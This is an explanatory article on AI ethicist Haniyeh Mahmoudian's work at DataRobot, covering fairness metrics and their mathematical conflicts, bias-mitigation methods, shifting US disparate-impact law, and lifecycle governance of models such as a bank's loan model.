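# Haniyeh Mahmoudian on bias, trust and governance in enterprise AI

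## Who is Haniyeh Mahmoudian, and how did she come to work on AI ethics?

Haniyeh Mahmoudian is a data scientist, trained as an astrophysicist, who works on bias in machine learning and on how organisations should oversee the AI they use. In April 2021 she became the first Global AI Ethicist at DataRobot, a Boston software company. A year later she joined the National AI Advisory Committee (NAIAC), an outside panel that Congress created in a 2020 law to advise the President on AI.

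Banks, employers and insurers use machine-learning models to decide who gets a loan, which job applicants to interview and what a policy should cost. The models learn from past records, and they can treat some groups of people differently from others or make more mistakes about them. Measurable differences of this kind are usually called algorithmic bias. Finding and reducing it is a large part of what companies mean by AI ethics, which also covers privacy, explanation and who is responsible when a system goes wrong.

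Mahmoudian's views are of interest mainly because she has worked on both engineering and policy. According to VentureBeat (2021), which interviewed her after giving her an award, she wrote fairness-testing code for DataRobot's commercial product and had briefed dozens of Congressional offices. Most of the published material about her comes from her employer, colleagues or short speaker biographies, so it matters who is making each claim.

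### From physics to data science

The fullest outline of her career is *Haniyeh Mahmoudian*, a profile on The Org, a website that publishes company organisation charts. It lists advanced degrees in physics from Sharif University of Technology in Tehran and a doctorate in astronomy and astrophysics from the University of Bonn. DataRobot's biographies confirm the doctorate but name only the field, not the thesis subject.

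After Bonn she moved into industry. The Org lists her as a data scientist at ACI Worldwide, which makes payments software, and as a senior data scientist at Oracle "concentrating on fairness in machine learning". At DataRobot, it lists her as a customer-facing data scientist and a data science researcher, as well as an ethicist. The profile gives no dates for these jobs, but if they are in reverse chronological order, as such lists usually are, she was already working on fairness when she joined DataRobot.

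Mahmoudian told VentureBeat that she became interested in AI ethics while working as a data scientist, when she enjoyed learning about new uses for AI but also saw areas where people needed to be cautious. She said that people without technical training could not follow a technical account of how a model behaved, and that just telling them their model was biased "doesn't solve anything either". They needed to know where to look and what to do next.

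That difficulty seems to have turned a research interest into a product. The data-labelling company Sama's notes to a March 2023 podcast, *DataRobot's Global AI Ethicist Haniyeh Mahmoudian, Ph.D* (2023), list among the topics what she realised was missing from DataRobot's platform and what she did to fill the gap. DataRobot's author page, *Haniyeh Mahmoudian*, says she "initiated" the bias and fairness feature. VentureBeat credited her with the code for one fairness test and for the plain-language explanations that accompany the results. At the time of the award, DataRobot (2021) said she played a "pivotal role" in implementing the feature. The safest reading of these differing accounts is probably that she started the feature and wrote part of it, while other engineers built the rest.

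### DataRobot and the ethicist's post

DataRobot became known for software that automates much of a data scientist's job. A customer typically starts with a table of past cases, such as several years of loans, with a column showing which borrowers defaulted. The software fits many candidate models to the table and compares how well they predict cases held back from the fitting. It then helps the customer deploy and monitor the chosen model. The software appeals to customers because it is fast and because it gives models to people who could not build them by hand. VentureBeat repeated a company figure of 2.5 million models a day.

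This helps to explain why such a firm would want an ethicist. Someone who has never built a model is less likely to ask whether it works equally well for men and women, and software that makes models easy to build will repeat that omission across many of them. DataRobot's customers also worked in sensitive fields. In the April 2021 release announcing Mahmoudian's appointment, DataRobot (2021) said its customers included a third of the Fortune 50, as well as large banks, health insurers and US defence and intelligence agencies.

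The company's stated reason was scepticism about AI, a more commercial concern because customers who distrust AI buy less of it. Ted Kwartler, its vice president of Trusted AI (DataRobot's framework for judging whether an AI system deserves trust), said in the release that some scepticism remained, mostly because of bias and a lack of transparency. Mahmoudian conceded to VentureBeat that industry used "responsible AI" as a buzzword, but argued that companies were also doing real work on it because they feared losing customers if the press exposed a biased system.

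Fear of a headline does give a company a reason to fix bias that a journalist or regulator could discover, but much less reason to fix bias that nobody outside the company can measure. Mahmoudian also wanted regulation, arguing that companies were working in grey areas without common standards.

DataRobot put her in charge of a new Applied AI Ethics Team, which was to write technical resources and governance frameworks, give customers practical guidance and speak for the company on AI ethics. A 2022 speaker biography, MIT Technology Review's *Haniyeh Mahmoudian*, also describes her as leading a team of applied AI ethicists who gave customers technical resources. A later profile on Qwoted, a service that connects journalists with experts, places her in the office of the chief technology officer and says she also planned how ethics features would go into the product. None of these descriptions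 gives the size of the team. They also don't mention any power to hold back a product or turn away a customer, so her influence presumably depended on persuasion and on what she could get built. That fits what she said on EqualAI's *In AI We Trust?*, a podcast from a non-profit that promotes responsible AI, where she presented company culture as a key element of responsible development and urged designers to involve a range of stakeholders.

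DataRobot announced Mahmoudian's appointment as Global AI Ethicist on April 21, 2021. It described the role as new and said she had previously been a data science researcher at the company, focusing on privacy, bias, trust and ethics. The Org lists her as Global AI Ethicist from June 2019 to September 2024, but the announcement is better evidence because it came from her employer at the time of the appointment. Most likely, she joined DataRobot in June 2019 and The Org lists her whole time there under her last title. If so, she had worked there for nearly two years, partly on fairness research, before becoming its ethicist.

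VentureBeat gave Mahmoudian its Women in AI award for responsibility and ethics in July 2021, and Forbes later named her an AI ethics leader.

### The COVID-19 forecasts

The most striking claims about Mahmoudian's work concern the pandemic, and they are also the hardest to check.

On March 20, 2020, DataRobot offered its software free to people working on COVID-19, including entrants in a research competition that the White House science office sponsored, and said its own data scientists were predicting new cases by US county (DataRobot, 2020). Sybert (2022), in *DataRobot Delivers COVID-19 Platform in Response to Pandemic; Phil Gurbacki Quoted*, reported the same announcement and added that the company had contributed to a data science working group at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

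The county forecasts then grew into a more ambitious effort. Sally Embrey, DataRobot's vice president of public health, said in Healthcare Digital's August 2021 interview *DataRobot* that the company had moved half of its research and development resources to the pandemic and had worked with the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) on vaccine trials.

An ordinary vaccine trial gives some volunteers the vaccine and others a placebo, then counts who falls ill as they go about their daily lives. It can't produce a result until enough of them have caught the disease, so it moves fastest where infections are about to rise. But if the organisers wait until a surge is visible, Embrey said, it will be over by the time they have built a site, found volunteers and given the injections.

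DataRobot therefore tried to predict surges eight to twelve weeks ahead. Many models at the time covered the whole country or a state, but DataRobot's worked at roughly the level of a census tract, an area of a few thousand people. The company also tracked where people were moving around and mixing more, which gave the virus more chances to spread. Recruiters could then start work in an area at risk within a day or two.

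The forecasts also mattered for fairness. Embrey recalled that the first online recruitment drives had brought in mostly white healthcare workers, and that the Food and Drug Administration had expressed its disappointment in July 2020. A map of predicted surges let recruiters choose places that also had large minority populations, which could make a trial both faster and more representative.

Embrey did not mention Mahmoudian or name a vaccine maker in that interview. Both links come from VentureBeat, which wrote that the US government had drawn on Mahmoudian's research into "risk level modeling" to improve its COVID-19 forecasting and that Moderna had used it for vaccine trials. VentureBeat also quoted Eric Hargan, the deputy secretary of HHS at the time of the work, who called her contribution "instrumental in assuring that the simulation was unbiased and fair in its predictions". He said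 the impact statement her team wrote for the simulation "broke new ground in AI public policy", and VentureBeat reported that the statement was under consideration as a model for legislation.

An AI impact statement normally describes the system's purpose, the people it could harm, the data it uses and what its makers have done about the risks. It is unclear whether this one did. VentureBeat did not describe its contents or name the legislation, and neither VentureBeat nor Hargan explained which groups the team compared, which measure of fairness it applied or whether it found a problem and corrected it. It is also unclear which group "her team" refers to. DataRobot announced the Applied AI Ethics Team as a new group in April 2021, but the trial recruitment that Embrey described took place in 2020, so the statement may well have come from an earlier, less formal group.

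Tsai, Jacobson and colleagues (2022) warn in *Algorithmic fairness in pandemic forecasting* that inequities in the underlying data can pass into a model's predictions and worsen the disparities of the pandemic. This could happen through testing. If a poor neighbourhood has few test sites, it will record few cases, and a model that learns from recorded cases will predict too few infections there. Trial organisers who follow the forecast will then open their sites elsewhere, and the project will again leave out the people it meant to include. A fairness review that compared predictions only with recorded cases would miss the error, because the forecast could still match the official count. So it would be important to know what data Mahmoudian's team compared its predictions with.

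Several other outlets reported DataRobot's part in the trials, but their reports were publicity for a DataRobot project and probably go back to the company, so they add less support than their number suggests. BigDATAwire's *DataRobot Introduces AI-Powered Anti-Pandemic Initiative ‘ContagionNET’* (2021) mentioned it as background to the launch of ContagionNET, the company's not-for-profit home testing scheme. So did Hawkins, in *DataRobot launches solution to defeat Covid-19*, who wrote that the forecasts had helped manufacturers select participants and prioritize the highest-risk locations. The notes to an April 2021 podcast with Embrey (Empowered Patient, 2021) also name the National Institutes of Health and the Food and Drug Administration as users.

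According to independent reporting on the website 1619 Education, Moderna's trial struggled at first to enrol Black and Latino participants, partly because the contract research firms behind three quarters of its nearly 100 sites had few contacts in those communities. DataRobot was trying to solve this problem, so the reporting makes the story plausible, but it doesn't show that DataRobot's forecasts changed where Moderna recruited.

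*Data-Driven COVID-19 Vaccine Development for Janssen*, a paper in an operations research journal, describes how the Janssen team used a forecasting model called DELPHI to pick trial sites in likely hotspots for the Johnson & Johnson vaccine in the second half of 2020. The paper presents this as the first successful use of machine learning to speed up a late-stage vaccine trial. The team may not have known about DataRobot's work, since companies often keep such projects private. Still, it published its method where other researchers could examine it, while the claim about Moderna rests on a sentence in an award article.

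Hargan did not work for DataRobot, and his department used the forecasts. His praise is therefore good evidence that HHS valued a fairness review that Mahmoudian helped lead, but much weaker evidence that the forecasts were fair. Showing that would require the figures.

### Since September 2024

There is little public record of Mahmoudian's work after DataRobot. The Org says she left in September 2024, but no better source confirms the date or names a later employer. Her DataRobot author page and Qwoted profile still give her the ethicist's title, but both are undated, and such pages often stay up unchanged after someone leaves a job. The only role The Org shows continuing after that is her NAIAC position, which it dates from April 2022 and calls "Advisor", while other biographies say "member". It lists the role as current, though it is unclear when the profile was last updated.

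DataRobot has changed what it sells. Its newsroom lists a suite for building generative AI applications in November 2024, followed in 2025 by a series of products for AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks with some independence. More recently, DataRobot's *AI for Life Sciences* has offered drug companies tools for building and governing agents. Mahmoudian's best-documented technical work relates to the company's earlier business, in which models made predictions about individual people and testers could compare those predictions across groups.

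## How does her approach measure and reduce bias in a model?

VentureBeat credited Mahmoudian with a fairness test for statistical parity, which means a model gives each group the favourable outcome at the same rate. Her plain-language explanations point users to the data behind a result, and she said they covered both single cases and the whole model.

She also argued that the choice of test should depend on how the model is used. In hiring, she would look for equal representation, because an employer probably wants a diverse workforce. In health care, she cared less about representation than about making sure the model "isn't wrongfully denying access" to patients.

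This view was common at DataRobot. The company's *How Do You Define Unfair Bias in AI?* cites a list of 21 definitions of fairness by Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist, who concluded that no single one fits every case. The software applies this idea through a questionnaire. According to *Bias and Fairness*, part of the product's documentation, a user who is unsure which metric to pick answers a series of questions and receives a recommendation, which the company describes as a guidepost and not necessarily the right answer. It's unclear whether Mahmoudian wrote the questionnaire, but it follows her reasoning closely.

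### The metrics

To run a test, the user names a protected attribute, such as gender, and a favourable outcome, such as being hired. According to DataRobot's *Bias and Fairness reference*, the software then calculates each group's score on the chosen metric and divides it by the highest group's score. The top group therefore gets 1, and the software compares the other groups' results with a threshold, which is 0.8 unless the user changes it.

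That number matches the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb from US employment practice that flags a group whose selection rate is below 80% of the most favoured group's. In DataRobot's example, 70 men and 30 women apply for jobs, and the model picks 60 of the men and 5 of the women. The selection rates are 86% and 17%, a ratio of about 0.19, so the model fails. DataRobot mistakenly calls the rule a law at one point. It is a guideline for spotting gaps that deserve a closer look, and an employer can fail it without breaking the law or lose a discrimination case despite passing it.

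The metrics differ in what they count. Suppose a model selects from a pool of qualified and unqualified applicants. TP (true positives) is the number of qualified applicants it selects, and FP (false positives) is the number of unqualified applicants it selects. FN (false negatives) is the number of qualified applicants it rejects, and TN (true negatives) is the number of unqualified applicants it rejects.

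| Metric | What must be equal across groups | Formula within each group |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional (statistical) parity | Share of the group that the model selects | (TP + FP) / (TP + FP + FN + TN) |
| False positive rate parity | Share of unqualified people that the model selects | FP / (FP + TN) |
| False negative rate parity | Share of qualified people that the model rejects | FN / (FN + TP) |
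| Predictive parity, usual research meaning | Share of selected people who are qualified (precision) | TP / (TP + FP) |
| Equal accuracy | Share of all decisions that are correct | (TP + TN) / (TP + FP + FN + TN) |

The term "predictive parity" has two meanings. Scott Reed, a data scientist on DataRobot's Applied AI Ethics team, used it in the DataRobot post *Bias in AI* (2021) for equal accuracy, the last row of the table. Researchers usually mean equal precision, and so does Faraday, another software vendor, in its published formulas. DataRobot's product measures precision under the name "Favorable Predictive Value Parity". A customer who read Reed's post and then a research paper could easily mistake a result about equal precision for one about equal accuracy.

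Mahmoudian's health-care example is about false negatives, where a model denies treatment to someone who needs it. DataRobot measures the share of qualified people who get the favourable outcome, which can hide a large gap in wrongful denials. Suppose a model approves treatment for 90% of the men who need it and 73% of the women. The ratio is 0.81, so the model passes at the default threshold of 0.8. But it wrongly denies 27% of the women, nearly three times the 10% rate for men. A threshold of 0.8 looks much too lenient for the harm she had in mind. Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, similarly suggests stricter limits for high-risk uses such as health care and looser ones for film recommendations.

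Her choice of proportional parity for hiring can also be defended because metrics based on errors treat the recorded outcome as the truth. If past managers turned down qualified women, the records will count those women as unqualified, and a model that copies the managers will appear to make few mistakes. Proportional parity would still show the gap because it ignores recorded outcomes. The same problem can arise in medicine, where a patient with an undiagnosed illness is recorded as healthy. Her division between the two fields is a sensible starting point, but it depends on how far the records can be trusted. *Fairness metrics in clinical predictive AI*, a 2025 review, found that even the definition of fairness remains unclear in that field.

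### Why a model cannot pass every test

Suppose one group of 100 applicants has 50 qualified people and another group of 100 has 20. A perfect model selects exactly those 70 people. It makes no errors, so it passes every error-based test in the table. But its selection rates are 50% and 20%, a ratio of 0.4, so it fails the four-fifths rule.

To reach 0.8 while still selecting 50 people from the first group, the model must select 40 from the second, including 20 who are unqualified. It could instead keep the 20 from the second group and select only 25 from the first, rejecting half of that group's qualified people. It could also combine the two. Each option introduces errors that the perfect model did not make. *Towards fair machine learning models* reports a similar objection from the computer scientist Moritz Hardt, who argued that demographic parity (another name for proportional parity)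 unnecessarily undermines the ideal predictor.

Error-based metrics also conflict with one another when a model makes mistakes, as real models do. A dispute over COMPAS, software that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, made this widely known. Both sides had correct figures, which Chun (2017) gives in *Bias is Mathematically Certain*. Among people who did not reoffend within two years, the software had rated black defendants high-risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. Its owner, Northpointe, replied that a given score meant the same thing for both groups, since about 60% of people with a score of seven reoffended, whether they were black or white.

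Alexandra Chouldechova showed in 2017 why this happens with yes-or-no decisions. Write p for the share of a group that is qualified, FPR for its false positive rate, FNR for its false negative rate and PPV for precision. The definitions in the table then give

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR).

If two groups have the same precision and the same false negative rate but different values of p, their false positive rates must differ, unless precision is perfect or the model selects no qualified people. For example, an imperfect model could have 80% precision and a 20% false negative rate in both of the earlier groups of 100. In the first group, it selects 40 qualified people and 10 of the 50 unqualified, a false positive rate of 20%. In the second, it selects 16 qualified people and 4 of the 80 unqualified, a rate of 5%. The model satisfies predictive parity in the research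 sense, but its accuracy is unequal, at 80% in the first group and 92% in the second.

In 2016, Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a related result for models that give scores. They showed that three conditions can all hold only if prediction is perfect or the groups have the same underlying rate of positive cases. The first is calibration, which means, for example, that about 70% of the people with a score of 70% in each group turn out to be positive cases. The second is that people who turn out to be positive cases have the same average score in each group, and the third is the same condition for negative cases. DataRobot offers the last two as its "Prediction Balance" metrics.

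Neither theorem covers proportional parity, but its conflict with equal error rates is also easy to derive. If both groups have the same error rates, the group with more qualified people will have the higher selection rate, unless the model selects unqualified people as often as qualified ones. The four-fifths rule allows only a limited difference in selection rates. With the two groups above and equal error rates, a model could reach a ratio of 0.8 only by selecting unqualified people at least half as often as qualified people, which would make it a poor model.

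Fairness metrics also conflict outside lending and hiring. *When Fairness Metrics Disagree* (2026) applied several common metrics to face recognition and found that they could support contradictory conclusions about whether a model was biased. Reed advised that someone has to choose which metric comes first, with help from lawyers and the people the model affects. That supports Mahmoudian's point about context, but it also means that an outsider learns very little from "we tested the model for bias" without knowing which metric was used and why it was chosen.

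### Reducing the gap

Reed suggested looking for the cause first. If the data has few examples of some groups, it may be possible to collect more. Other columns may also stand in for the protected attribute, as a postcode can for race. He proposed finding these columns by training a second model to predict the protected attribute and checking which columns it relies on. Mahmoudian had a similar aim for the explanations, which were supposed to send people back to the data.

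DataRobot also offers two automatic methods. The first, reweighing, changes how much each past case counts in training. Weights & Biases, which makes tools for machine-learning developers, credits the method to Faisal Kamiran and Toon Calders (2012). Its standard weight is

weight = (group's share of all cases × outcome's share of all cases) / share of all cases with both that group and that outcome.

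The top of the fraction is how common the combination would be if group and outcome were unrelated, and the bottom is how common it actually is. Combinations that are rarer than expected therefore count for more.

One example is the Adult dataset, a public table of incomes that researchers often use for fairness tests. According to AIhub's *A principled approach for data bias mitigation* (2026), about 11% of the women in it earn more than $50,000, compared with 31% of the men and 24% of everyone. A high-earning woman gets a weight of 0.24/0.11, or about 2.2, and a high-earning man gets 0.24/0.31, or about 0.8. Lower earners get about 0.85 if they are women and 1.1 if they are men. After weighting, high earners make up 24% of each group, so a model trained on the table is less likely to associate high income with men. It may still learn that association through other columns, so balancing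 the data this way doesn't guarantee equal predictions.

The second method, rejection-option classification, leaves the trained model alone and changes some of its decisions. In the usual version it works like this:

1. The model gives each person a score, with a cut-off of, say, 0.5 for the favourable outcome.
2. The method marks out a band around the cut-off, perhaps from 0.4 to 0.6, where the model is least certain.
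3. Inside the band, members of the disadvantaged group get the favourable outcome and members of the advantaged group do not.
4. Outside the band, the decisions stand. A tester can try wider or narrower bands until the chosen metric is acceptable.

The method changes only the predictions closest to the cutoff, so it should reduce accuracy only slightly if the band is narrow. But closing a large gap between groups may require a wide band.

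DataRobot (2022) announced automated bias mitigation in June of that year. The company had credited Mahmoudian with a role in "testing and mitigation" eleven months earlier, but it has not said how much of the automated version was her work. In the announcement's example, by senior product manager Natalie Bucklin, a model predicted whether people earned more than $50,000. It initially predicted the higher income for women at 0.21 times the rate for men. After rejection-option processing, the ratio was 0.89, above the 0.8 threshold.

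The first figure, 0.21, is the share of women predicted to have a high income divided by the share of men. Bucklin explained it as 0.21 women for every man with a high predicted income, which would be true only if the data held equal numbers of women and men. If the model predicted a high income for 30% of men both before and after the change, it did so for about 6% of women before and 27% after. Bucklin did not give the actual rates, so the improvement could have come from more high-income predictions for women, fewer for men, or both.

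Her data look very much like the Adult dataset. If that is what they are, the share of women with a high income was about 0.35 times the share of men. In that case, the original model exaggerated a real gap, and the corrected model predicted a gap much smaller than the real one. If the corrected model had predicted a high income for 31% of men, it would have predicted one for about 28% of women. Only 11% of women had one, so most of those predictions for women would have been wrong. Whether the correction is an improvement depends on how the model is used. Someone setting salaries might not want to repeat a pattern that past discrimination helped create, but a lender that overestimates a woman's income could leave her with a debt she can't repay.

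Bucklin plotted accuracy against fairness but did not say in the text how much accuracy had changed. DataRobot says that mitigation typically reduces accuracy slightly. AIhub reports no significant loss of accuracy when researchers trained six kinds of model on corrected versions of three datasets, including Adult. Because the researchers corrected the data by adding or removing records, the result is only weak evidence about the effect of changing a trained model's predictions.

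### What a passing score leaves out

Proportional parity does not restrict how a model chooses people within a group, so an employer could pick the best-qualified men, choose women at random, and still pass. Equal numbers at one stage of hiring also may not lead to equal numbers at the next. *Hiring with Fairness Constraints* models an algorithm that must shortlist as many women as men, followed by a manager who hires the best person on the list. Even if the men and women are equally qualified and neither the algorithm nor the manager is biased, the constraint can fail to increase the number of women hired. This result is theoretical, but it is directly relevant to Mahmoudian's hiring example because she wanted a diverse workforce, and a shortlist is only a step towards one.

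A model can also pass bias tests for women and for black applicants separately while treating black women badly. AIhub stresses this problem. DataRobot's automatic mitigation does not solve it by itself, because it corrects for only one protected attribute at a time and cannot run again on a model it has already corrected.

Black, Naidu and colleagues complain in *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* that bias mitigation in practice often means just enforcing an arbitrarily chosen metric. Mahmoudian partly addresses this by insisting that the metric be chosen to suit the model's use, which makes the choice less arbitrary. Her approach doesn't settle whether a model should make the decision at all. Golnoosh Farnadi, a researcher quoted in Mila's *Making AI fairer*, warned that a fairer model may still do harm in a high-stakes system, and wanted people to supervise such models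 instead of leaving decisions to them.

### The legal question

US employment law recognizes two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating someone differently because of race or sex. Disparate impact means using a practice that looks neutral but screens out one group more than another without a good enough business reason. Proportional parity is a way of detecting disparate impact, but some ways of correcting it risk disparate treatment.

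Rejection-option processing carries the clearest legal risk. With a band from 0.4 to 0.6, a woman needs a score of about 0.4 and a man needs 0.6, so the method in effect sets a separate cut-off for each sex. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to use different cut-offs on employment-related tests because of race or sex, though a court might or might not treat a model's score as such a test. DataRobot suggests leaving the protected attribute out of training where the law prohibits its use as an input. Bucklin did leave gender out, but the processing step still uses each person's gender to decide whose result to change. Reweighing seems legally safer because the finished model can score people without that information.

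Federal policy has since moved against disparate impact. On June 9, 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the disparate-impact guidelines of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces employment discrimination law, were unconstitutional. Knappenberger (2026) reported in *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional* that the office argued the guidelines "pressure employers to engage in race-based decision-making". The office would let an employer defend a practice merely by showing that it was rational or convenient for a valid business purpose. A worker would have to prove that the practice itself caused the gap and that a less harmful alternative would work equally well.

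The law professors Pauline Kim and Olatunde Johnson dispute this. In an abstract that appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Kim & Johnson on the Constitutionality of Disparate Impact* (2026), they argue that the opinion mischaracterises how the standard of proof works and misreads the statute. The opinion doesn't bind the courts or repeal the statute, so workers can still bring their own claims.

The EEOC is moving in the same direction as the Justice Department. According to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*, a proposal to rescind its decades-old hiring guidelines has gone to the White House for review. These are probably the Uniform Guidelines, which contain the four-fifths rule. Greene (2026) writes in *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers* that the commission also voted 2–1 in July 2026 to propose ending the annual reports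 in which larger employers count their workers by sex and race.

An employer can still run a parity test, but has less reason to fear the federal government if the model fails and more reason to worry about correcting it by group. If DataRobot's comparison of corrected and uncorrected models showed one with a smaller gap and equal accuracy, a worker could still cite that model in court as the less harmful alternative.

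### Language models

All of these metrics need decisions that can be counted and a record of who belongs to which group. An employer with records of applicants' groups can therefore use them to test a language model that sorts job applications into yes and no. A chatbot that writes free text is harder to test, because there may be no favourable outcome to count and no record of race or gender.

In the December 2026 interview *Studying covert dialect bias of large language models*, Smith (2026) spoke to Chowdhury Abdullah and Rita Orji about a test that avoids part of this problem. Abdullah and Orji gave ten open-weight models the same sentences in Standard American English, African American Vernacular English, Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin. They asked each model to judge the speaker as a possible tenant, neighbour or roommate, and compared how strongly it associated the speaker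 with words such as "reliable" or "irresponsible". The meaning stayed the same, so Abdullah attributes any difference to the dialect.

The test compares two versions of the same statement, so it avoids the problem of comparing populations with different rates of qualification. Its weakness is that it doesn't measure real decisions. Abdullah locates the bias in the probabilities that a model assigns to words, and says ordinary tests of the finished text will miss it. Those probabilities might lead a landlord's screening tool to refuse applicants, or they might make no difference to its answers. Finding out would also require counting decisions, using the older metrics. Orji recommends testing a system before release on the dialects its users speak.

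In a simple multiple-choice test for bias, a language model that merely favours the last answer could look unbiased if that answer were always "cannot be determined". Dilmegani, in *Bias in AI*, therefore asked 114 models, some of them non-generative, each question twice, with "cannot be determined" first in one list and last in the other.

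## What does she say an organisation must do to govern AI, including generative AI?

Mahmoudian thought people linked AI ethics too closely to bias. She told VentureBeat in 2021 that ethics is "about the whole process", and that a model which simply performs badly can also affect people in ways that some would call unethical. A fairness test may miss this. For example, a loan model that wrongly refuses half of the creditworthy men and half of the creditworthy women performs badly, but its false negative rates are equal for both groups.

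She also had a tactical reason. When ethics means only fairness, she said, some people see it as one group imposing its views on everyone else. A question about whether the model works is harder to dismiss.

She advised companies to understand their own process, adopt a framework and use the parts that suit their industry and projects. In the podcast for Sama, she treated ethics as part of the broader question of whether to trust a system, as it is in DataRobot's framework.

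### The Trusted AI framework

DataRobot's *Trusted AI 101* describes trust as a relationship between a person and a system, so no product can come with trust built in. The guide sorts the grounds for trust into 13 dimensions across three categories.

| Category | Main question | Dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | How well does the model predict? | Data quality; accuracy; robustness and stability; speed |
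| Operations | How reliable is the system around the model? | Compliance; security; humility; governance and monitoring; business rules |
| Ethics | Does the model fit the organisation's values, and what does it do to people? | Privacy; bias and fairness; explainability and transparency; impact |

Robustness and stability mean the model behaves predictably when its data is messy or changes. Humility covers what the system does when a prediction is uncertain, such as alerting a person. Business rules determine when and how the organisation uses the model's output. Impact covers whom the model affects and whether the organisation needs it.

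The dimensions can conflict. In DataRobot's *Trusted AI Cornerstones* (2021), the data scientist Sarah Khatry noted that telling users how confident a model is may help them trust it, but may also expose some of its workings. The framework is a good list of things to examine, but a company still has to decide which matters more in a case like this.

Government Transformation's *What does it take to trust AI?* credits the framework's design to the company's "Ethical AI team", so it would be wrong to call it Mahmoudian's. Her colleague Jett Oristaglio set out the same three pillars on Dataversity, a data-management site, and Khatry explained each dimension in DataRobot's *How to Build Trust in AI* (2021). The Org says Mahmoudian worked on a responsible AI framework but doesn't name it. Her clearest contribution is to bias and fairness, because she started that feature in the product. Her company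 biography also lists privacy, robustness and stability among her research subjects, so she may have shaped those dimensions too.

### People, process and technology

In *Testimony of Haniyeh Mahmoudian, Global AI Ethicist*, Mahmoudian (2023) defined AI governance as the rules, policies and procedures for managing AI while an organisation develops, deploys and continues to use it. She wrote the testimony for a House subcommittee on military technology, but very little in the definition is specific to the military. She testified on her own behalf, not DataRobot's.

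She divided the work into people, process and technology. The people who build, deploy or use a system need enough education in AI and its ethics to do their part. The process has to cover the whole lifecycle and make clear who is responsible for the system and its results. The technology has to let people monitor the system, trace its decisions and step in to correct it. That last requirement is probably the hardest to meet, since a company can easily buy a dashboard without giving anyone the authority to act on what it shows.

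DataRobot had already used this division in a three-part series with Amazon Web Services in November 2021. Kwartler wrote the first part, DataRobot's *How to Build & Govern Trusted AI Systems* (2021), and named four roles: business leaders who define the problem, data scientists who build the model, IT staff who run it, and "consumers" of its output. The consumers include both the company's compliance team and the person whose application the model scores.

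According to Reed's part for DataRobot, a company first rates the risk of a decision, which helps it settle how much to leave to the model and where a person should intervene. It then writes an impact assessment with the people involved at each step, covering where the data came from, how the team built the model, whether the model is biased and how the company will use it. Mahmoudian had told Nichols (2021), in *Leaked AI regulation*, that DataRobot already applied risk and impact assessments to its own projects. She thought AI needed this extra care because of its reach, since a biased hiring system could do much more damage than a biased hiring manager.

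### A loan model from data to monitoring

*Data Ethics*, a slide presentation Kwartler and Mahmoudian gave to a federal data committee in March 2021, uses small-business loans to show how a model gets from an idea into use. The example below, about an imaginary bank, builds on theirs. The division of duties is illustrative and based mainly on Kwartler's roles, because Mahmoudian lists the stages in her testimony but doesn't say who does what.

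Before anyone collects data, the head of small-business lending starts the impact assessment by writing down what the model is for, whom it could harm and who can switch it off.

At the data stage, a data scientist checks where the loan records came from and what is missing from them. One gap is unavoidable, because the bank knows whether its borrowers repaid but not whether the businesses it refused would have. The data scientist keeps a record of the data's sources, dates and known gaps.

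The same person then develops the model and checks for leakage, which is the use of information that would not be available when the bank makes its decision. For example, the number of reminder letters sent to a borrower would predict default very well in old records, but a new applicant has received none. The record for this stage is a version history of the models the team tried, with its reasons for choosing one.

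Testing should go to someone who did not build the model, such as an analyst in the bank's risk team. The analyst measures its errors on loans that the data scientist held back, compares groups on the chosen fairness metric and tries unusual or incomplete applications. The bank must also choose a cut-off. Kwartler and Mahmoudian pointed out that a low one extends too much credit and a high one misses good opportunities. Suppose the bank earns $5,000 on a loan that is repaid and loses $45,000 on a default. If p is the probability of repayment, it breaks even when

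5,000 × p = 45,000 × (1 − p),

which gives p = 0.9. The analyst's report records the results, the cut-off and the assumptions behind it.

At deployment, a named executive approves the report and the IT team puts the model into service. The slides use two retailers, each with revenue of $5 million, to show why a cut-off alone is too crude. One has 22 employees and has traded for 10 months, and the other has 24 employees and has traded for 13, yet they fall on opposite sides of the cut-off. If the model scored them at 0.89 and 0.91, it would barely distinguish between them. The bank could apply the humility dimension by sending every score from 0.87 to 0.93 to a loan officer. Because the officer may be biased too, the system would log the score, the model version, the main reasons for the prediction and any change the officer made.

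Monitoring then falls to the IT and risk teams. Bucklin showed in DataRobot's *How to Build and Govern Trusted AI Systems* (2021) how a model that treated men and women alike at launch could become biased as new data came in. Accuracy is slower to check because a default may take a year or more to appear, so the bank has to watch for earlier signs, such as applicants who differ greatly from those in the training data. It logs each alert and the response to it. It also needs someone who can pause the model and return to manual decisions, because logging alone doesn't prevent harm.

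### Do the methods exist, and do companies use them?

Mahmoudian told Congress that the methods for this kind of oversight already existed. She listed finding and reducing bias, explaining decisions, protecting privacy and continuous monitoring, but said they "have not been widely employed".

For a loan model, she was mostly right that the methods existed. By late 2021 DataRobot was selling tools for many of the steps above, although no tool could choose the fairness metric or recover the missing records of refused applicants. Her claim about use also fits BigDATAwire's *ChatGPT Brings Ethical AI Questions to the Forefront* (2023), which said many companies had moved slowly on AI ethics because no national regulation forced them to move faster.

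More recent evidence shows where the risks arise more clearly than how many companies control them. MIT CISR, a research centre that studies how companies use information systems, drew on 62 interviews with data and technology executives from 41 organisations in the first half of 2025. The executives belonged to the centre's research board, so their companies are probably more careful than average, and the interviews can't reliably show how common good governance is.

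Her lifecycle is harder to apply when an organisation uses a vendor's generative model. MIT Sloan's summary of the research separates "embedded" risks, which come with the model, from "enacted" risks, which come from how an organisation sets it up and uses it. Embedded risks include poor training data and changes in behaviour after a vendor's update, and the customer does not fully control them. A bank can inspect every stage of a loan model it builds itself, but if it uses another company's language model, it joins the lifecycle near the end, after that company has collected the data and trained the model.

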